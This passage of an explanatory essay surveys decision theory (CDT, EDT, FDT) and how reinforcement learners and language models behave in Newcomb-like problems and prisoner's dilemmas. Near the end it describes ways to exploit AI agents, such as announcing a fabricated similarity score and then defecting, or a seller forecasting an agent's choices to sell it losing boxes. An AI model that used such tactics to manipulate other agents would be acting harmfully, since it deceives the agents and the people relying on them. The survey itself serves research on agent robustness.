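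Schwarz points out that how well each theory performs depends on what one counts. Among agents who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. FDT agents often do better if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed, and Schwarz agrees that this would matter to an engineer designing an agent. But he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational, and he admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. This is much the same disagreement as the one over whether one-boxers and two-boxers have equal opportunities. Schwarz's point doesn't help CDT in the Opt-Out, where paying is worse than refusing whichever way one counts.

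In another of Schwarz's cases, someone who would be miserable with children is deciding whether to have them. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* supposes that life is worth $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them, and that there is a 99% chance that the father made the same choice. An FDT agent then values having children at $99,000 and not having them at $10,000. A CDT agent takes its own existence for granted, has no children and is $900,000 better off.

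The post replies that the comparison is unfair because only the FDT agent shares its father's procedure. If every agent's father had followed that agent's own theory, most CDT agents wouldn't exist. That makes the comparison more equal, but the FDT agent still gives up most of its happiness to secure a birth that has already happened. This loss isn't exploitation, because nobody profits from it.

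Schwarz would protect agents from blackmail by changing what they want. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. That wouldn't help in the Adversarial Offer, because a CDT buyer thinks that buying the better box will cost the seller at least 50 cents on average. A grudge against the seller would only make the buyer more eager to buy it.

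### Supposing that a fixed procedure gave a different answer

A deterministic procedure can return only one output for a given input, so when an FDT agent considers any other option, it must suppose something mathematically impossible, much as if it supposed that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for working out what would follow, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

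Schwarz raises three difficulties with supposing that FDT recommends an act it doesn't recommend. First, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so if FDT recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Second, an agent that supposes the falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, since basic arithmetic may imply that the supposition is false. Third, it is unclear whether the agent should hold fixed what its procedure returns in other problems. If it shouldn't, it might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which could be true.

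These gaps don't affect the verdicts in the table, because each story specifies what depends on the procedure. But a real agent would have to work this out for itself. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two approaches in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. One uses diagrams like the one above. In the other, an agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if my procedure returns this, the payoff is 10".

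### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem shows how searching for proofs can go wrong. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. The mathematical version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the agent 10 for crossing if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, 0 for crossing if they aren't, and 5 for staying away. Mathematicians are confident that the axioms are consistent, so the agent should cross.

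Suppose the agent reasons from these axioms and follows two rules. The first is the chicken rule: if it can prove that it will stay away, it crosses. The second applies otherwise: it stays away if it can prove that crossing pays 0, and crosses if it can't. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays 0. The second rule then tells the agent to stay away, so it could cross only because of the first rule.
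2. In that case, it would have proved that it will stay away. But it could also check that this proof makes it cross, so it could prove both. The axioms would then be inconsistent.
3. If the axioms are inconsistent, crossing pays 0. So if there is a proof that crossing pays 0, crossing really does pay 0.
4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. The agent can therefore prove that crossing pays 0.

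The agent stays away and gets 5, although the bridge would have held. A ferry operator beside the bridge could charge the agent almost the full value of getting across.

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that we could identify the real consequences of an impossible supposition by their much shorter proofs. This example counts against his conjecture, because the proof that crossing yields 0 is short, but crossing wouldn't really have yielded 0. According to *Troll Bridge*, giving the agent a different second rule doesn't help much either, because we can change what the troll counts as a bad reason to fit the new rule.

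The agent avoids crossing because it treats crossing as evidence that its own reasoning is broken. This is much the same mistake as giving up smoking because smoking is evidence of having a harmful gene. Similarly, a chess player who sees a winning move that puts the queen in danger might reason that only bad players endanger their queens, and that a bad player would bungle the win. Demski has defended EDT against examples like the chess player but doesn't think those defences work for Troll Bridge.

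This creates a difficulty for Demski, because an agent that satisfies the Dutch book argument simply by following EDT refuses to cross. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls the problem "real and concerning". If the agent instead calculates the causal expectation separately, it can suppose that it crosses while still assuming that its arithmetic is sound. It values crossing at about 10 and crosses. Crossing is then no longer a sign of faulty reasoning, so the conditional expectation is also about 10. The two figures agree, as the Dutch book argument requires, even though the agent did not define one in terms of the other. Demski hopes to secure this kind of agreement in general.

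### When a correlation counts as logical

FDT also needs a way to tell whether a predictor is running the agent's procedure or merely using evidence correlated with it. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. If the minus sign means "negative" on the foreign calculator, the two are running different algorithms. If it means "positive", they are running the same one. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that the foreign calculator must compute the ordinary answer before changing its sign, so the results are linked either way. A commenter answers that one could just as well say the ordinary calculator computes the foreign answer first. Soares and Levinstein accept that FDT needs a theory of when two different algorithms are similar enough.

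MacAskill also imagines a series of physical processes, ranging from one as simple as a gene to a full predictor, that influence both people's choices and the contents of the box. An FDT agent would take both boxes in the gene case and one box in the predictor case, so somewhere in between, a tiny physical change would alter its choice. The post answers that the right choice depends on whether the process computes the agent's decision function. Someone who fills the box based only on a trait, such as a gene, isn't computing that function, so an FDT agent should still take both boxes.

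Under this answer, some sellers could exploit an FDT agent. Suppose a gene the buyer can't detect influences whether people choose B1 or B2, and the seller uses it to forecast purchases with 75% accuracy. Her forecast doesn't depend on the output of the buyer's procedure, so he holds it fixed, as a CDT buyer would. He expects to gain at least $0.50 from one of the boxes, so he buys it, and loses $0.25 on average. An EDT buyer refuses, because EDT treats both kinds of correlation the same way.

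A seller who combines both methods can also exploit the buyer. Suppose she runs an exact copy of his procedure 20% of the time and otherwise relies on the gene, with about 69% accuracy, so that her overall accuracy is still 75%. When he supposes that he buys a box, he takes it to be empty in the 20% of cases where she used the copy. In the other 80%, at least one box looks to him at least 50% likely to be full. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.8 × 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.20 by buying it, but he loses 25 cents on average. At these prices, she is sure of a sale as long as she uses the copy less than a third of the time.

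Some statistical evidence is unlike the gene. If the seller's data came from other people who use the buyer's procedure, the buyer should suppose that their choices would have changed along with his, so he may refuse. But a buyer who can't find out how the seller makes her forecasts can't work out what FDT recommends.

### What the formal models show

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had FDT agents compete with agents that always defect, as a CDT agent would, and agents that always cooperate. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 7, mutual defection pays 4, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. Each agent received a signal that identified its opponent's type with 90% accuracy. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. More successful agents had more offspring,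 and FDT agents took over. They did so even when defectors were initially far more common, but only if occasional mutations changed some agents' types. FDT agents had an advantage only when the signal was at least about 65% accurate, because they also defected when it was less accurate.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, FDT agents took over in three of six runs with random prizes and random predictor accuracies above 50%. These results show that being predictably cooperative can benefit an agent when others can read its intentions fairly well. They don't show how FDT agents would respond to a seller, because nobody in the simulation designed offers to exploit them. Topper also left out EDT, which recommends cooperating with a twin for different reasons, so the prisoner's dilemma results can't show that FDT does better than EDT.

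MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two features of FDT. They add a node to the causal diagram to represent the rule that produces the agent's choice. An updateless agent chooses this rule without considering its observations. An FDT agent does the same, but also treats logical connections as causal. An updateless CDT agent has only the first feature. It takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but defects against a twin with the same source code, because changing its own rule doesn't physically change its twin's.

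This distinction matters in the Adversarial Offer. An updateless CDT buyer refuses if the seller examined the buyer's own rule, because he supposes that a different rule would have led to a different forecast. (Under policy-based CDT, he buys if he makes his plan only after the forecast.) But the updateless buyer buys a box if the seller separately built a copy from the same source code, because he treats the copy as he would a twin. An FDT buyer refuses in both cases.

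MacDermott and colleagues also describe an epistemic problem for FDT. Experiments can reveal physical causes, but nobody knows how to discover logical ones from observation. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only correlations and gives the same answers as FDT in the three problems they compare.

A related question is whether an agent would want to keep its decision rule, which a CDT buyer on Monday would not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory on when agents keep their properties over time.

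Sjölander asks which theory would make people richest in Newcomb's problem if a policymaker could get everyone to follow it. CDT does better than EDT only if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a "both boxes" forecast by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.1 percentage points with the usual prizes. The result also applies to other theories that have everyone make the same choice, so FDT does as well as EDT if it recommends one box.

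Under this standard, the predictor's current accuracy matters less than whether the forecasts would change along with people's decision theories. A predictor who relies only on age and education might be accurate today but fail to notice that everyone had switched to CDT. The seller in the Adversarial Offer could make the same mistake. If she had correctly forecast that a group of people would refuse, and they all switched to CDT without her forecasts changing, each would find $3 in whichever box they bought and make $2. They would start losing money once her forecasts reflected the switch.

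## Testing learning systems and language models

Computer programs are the most obvious targets for a predictor, because anyone who has the code can run it in advance. In 2020, Stephen Casper surveyed decision-theoretic weaknesses that an adversary might exploit in advanced AI systems. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes a warning from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that following CDT could make AI systems "susceptible to acausal money pumps".

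Unlike the agents discussed so far, most AI systems don't have an explicit decision rule. They learn from rewards or examples, so we can only find out how they treat correlations by working out what their training favours or by testing them.

### Learners that record their results

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A value-based learner does this by estimating the reward from each action and usually taking the one with the highest estimate.

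Suppose a value-based learner faces the Adversarial Offer many times, and the seller predicts each purchase with 75% accuracy. The learner will record an average of about −$0.25 for buying either box and $0 for refusing, so it will learn to refuse. These averages are the conditional expectations that EDT uses. The learner doesn't need to know that the seller exists, because her predictions affect the results it averages. It will still lose some money while learning.

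*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a similar result for SARSA, a standard value-based algorithm. SARSA learned the action with the highest expected utility in simple versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that the result can change if the predictor foresees only the learner's policy, meaning the learner's probability of picking each action. They consider this realistic for AI because someone with the source code may know these probabilities without knowing which action the program will pick.

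In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5. If the learner takes one box with probability p, the opaque box holds 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The expected rewards are:

- one box: 10p
- both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy and earns 10. But for any given p, taking both boxes earns 5 more in the learner's records, so the learner takes both increasingly often and ends up earning 5. It behaves like a CDT agent here because its random pick gives no information about the prediction beyond what the probabilities already give.

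Bell and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars. If a car varied its driving style at random from day to day, it might learn that careful driving works best. But once other drivers knew that cars of this type were always careful, they might start cutting in front of them.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, if a value-based learner keeps trying every action and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no other action has a higher expected reward given the policy. A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change continuously with the learner's probabilities of choosing each action, but the learner may never reach it.

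In *Death in Damascus*, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner almost always picks the action that currently looks best and only occasionally tries another, so it can't follow this policy and never settles. A "softmax" learner gives every action some probability and favours those with higher estimated value. In simulations of a variant of *Death in Damascus*, it reliably found the ratifiable policy if it became less random slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which a softmax learner almost surely never settles.

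They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner, where a win was worth 1 and a loss −10. Neither kind of learner seemed to settle, though they couldn't prove that this always happens.

The seller in the Adversarial Offer would do badly if she knew only the buyer's probabilities. If she forecasts by running a copy of the learner with different random numbers, the only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, as with an unpredictable coin, for an average gain of 50 cents. An epsilon-greedy learner would often find its favourite box empty, but it would stop favouring that box once the box's average payoff fell below zero. The seller could make a steady profit only if she predicted the buyer's actual purchases and the buyer didn't learn from its losses.

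Learners can avoid this mistake in Newcomb's problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing for this kind of ability by putting learners in environments that can simulate them and respond to what they would have done.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

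In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of hypotheses without having to give each one a probability, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque box. The predictor read the agent's policy and forecast its choice with a set accuracy. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent took only the opaque box when the accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case.

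This test involved no learning, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. That left no uncertainty for the worst-case rule to apply to, so the agent took one box only because it compared policies. Aryal and colleagues say that the agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they report no results for any other agent in this test and acknowledge that an EDT agent would also take one box.

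They did compare the infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian agents in another test, where agents repeatedly choose between two slot-machine arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse case. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the world.

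| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs. In a dangerous environment, it does no better than a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs, and it does considerably worse when the environment is usually safe. These results are useful evidence about caution, but nobody in this test predicts what the agent will do.

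### Questions of skill and attitude

Language models can also answer questions about decision theory directly. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 skill questions and 130 attitude questions. The skill questions have correct answers, such as what a theory recommends in a specific case. The attitude questions have no agreed answer and include whether the model itself would take one box.

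The original study found that models with higher scores on the skill questions or on general tests were more likely to favour taking one box. Skill scores are now close to the maximum. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the skill questions correctly, while random guessing would get 40%. Such a model can probably work out what EDT recommends, but it might still disagree with EDT and buy a losing box.

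The attitude questions can't show precisely which theory a model favours, because EDT and FDT agree on most of them. Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's authors, examined 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, and thought the two theories gave the same answer on 13 of them.

A model's stated view may also not reflect a consistent decision rule. The author of *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* informally asked seven models from early 2026 about Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The author then reduced the million to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the conditional expectations become:

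- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 = $1,010.01

EDT now favours taking both boxes unless the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box. A few conversations can't establish how these models usually behave, but Grok's answer suggests that a model can take one box without following the calculation that is supposed to justify that choice.

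### Training a model towards CDT

Training can change a model's stated views. In an August 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

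For each prompt, the experimenters generated 16 responses and scored each by how many points its choice would earn on average against the others. Whatever the other responses did, defecting earned about 1 point more than cooperating, so training reinforced defection. But copies earn 1 point each if they all cooperate and 0 if they all defect. The training compared actions in the same way as Bell and colleagues' learner, which evaluated each action while holding its policy fixed.

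After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 trials.

The experimenters chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to produce. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games exactly like these, and that other training might easily reverse the effect. Still, the experiment shows that a company could push a model towards CDT without meaning to.

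### Cooperating with a similar model

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use information about how similar they are to another player. They tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma and a smaller group on four other games, telling each model to maximise its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other player earned 0.

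When told nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten responses at each level.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at 80% similarity, then falls to zero |
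| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices throughout, with cooperation rising slowly |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from zero to 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80% similarity |

The last group's behaviour is close to what EDT recommends. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 0.5. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10, this threshold fell to 0.2 or 0.1. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10–30%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points, so they probably weren't cooperating out of kindness.

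The results were less consistent in other conditions. Most models cooperated less in a three-player game. When the researchers described the same scores as measuring difference instead of similarity, Gemma cooperated only if the stated difference was 0%.

More worryingly, some models relied on meaningless scores. In one condition, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses assigned to the two players. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised that the score was irrelevant, but even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. If the players' choices are unrelated, a player who cooperates gets one point less whatever the other player does. An opponent could exploit this mistake by announcing a high but meaningless score and then defecting. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated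 scores to manipulate AI agents.

Models may also cooperate without being given a score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead. The researchers explain this with a theoretical agent that is unsure how it makes its own decisions. It infers from behaviour that its partner is similar to itself, then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate too.

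### Whether a model would buy a box

None of these studies reports a result for the Adversarial Offer. A model whose questionnaire answers favor EDT or FDT might still buy a box when the purchase has real consequences, which a questionnaire doesn't test.

Cooperating with a similar model and refusing a losing offer can also have different causes. To cooperate for EDT's reasons, a model has to treat its own choice as evidence that the other player will cooperate too. It could refuse the Adversarial Offer simply because it distrusts the seller. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, ignoring a similar correlation, which is some evidence that it would buy a box. But it might still refuse out of caution.

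Varying the prize would help separate these explanations. Suppose a tester gives a model a budget, lets it refuse for free, and tells it truthfully that the seller is 75% accurate and that each box costs $1. A risk-neutral buyer will buy a box if the prize is above $2 when following CDT, but only if it is above $4 when following EDT. A model that refuses when the prize is $3 and buys when it is $5 is behaving as EDT recommends, whereas one that refuses in both cases may just be cautious.

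The tester would also need to ensure that the stated accuracy is true. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running a copy doesn't reveal for certain what the model will do next. But if the copies buy B1 three-quarters of the time and B2 otherwise, the seller can reach 75% accuracy by always forecasting B1. If they choose the boxes equally often and unpredictably, she can't profit from the model, even if it reasons exactly as CDT recommends.
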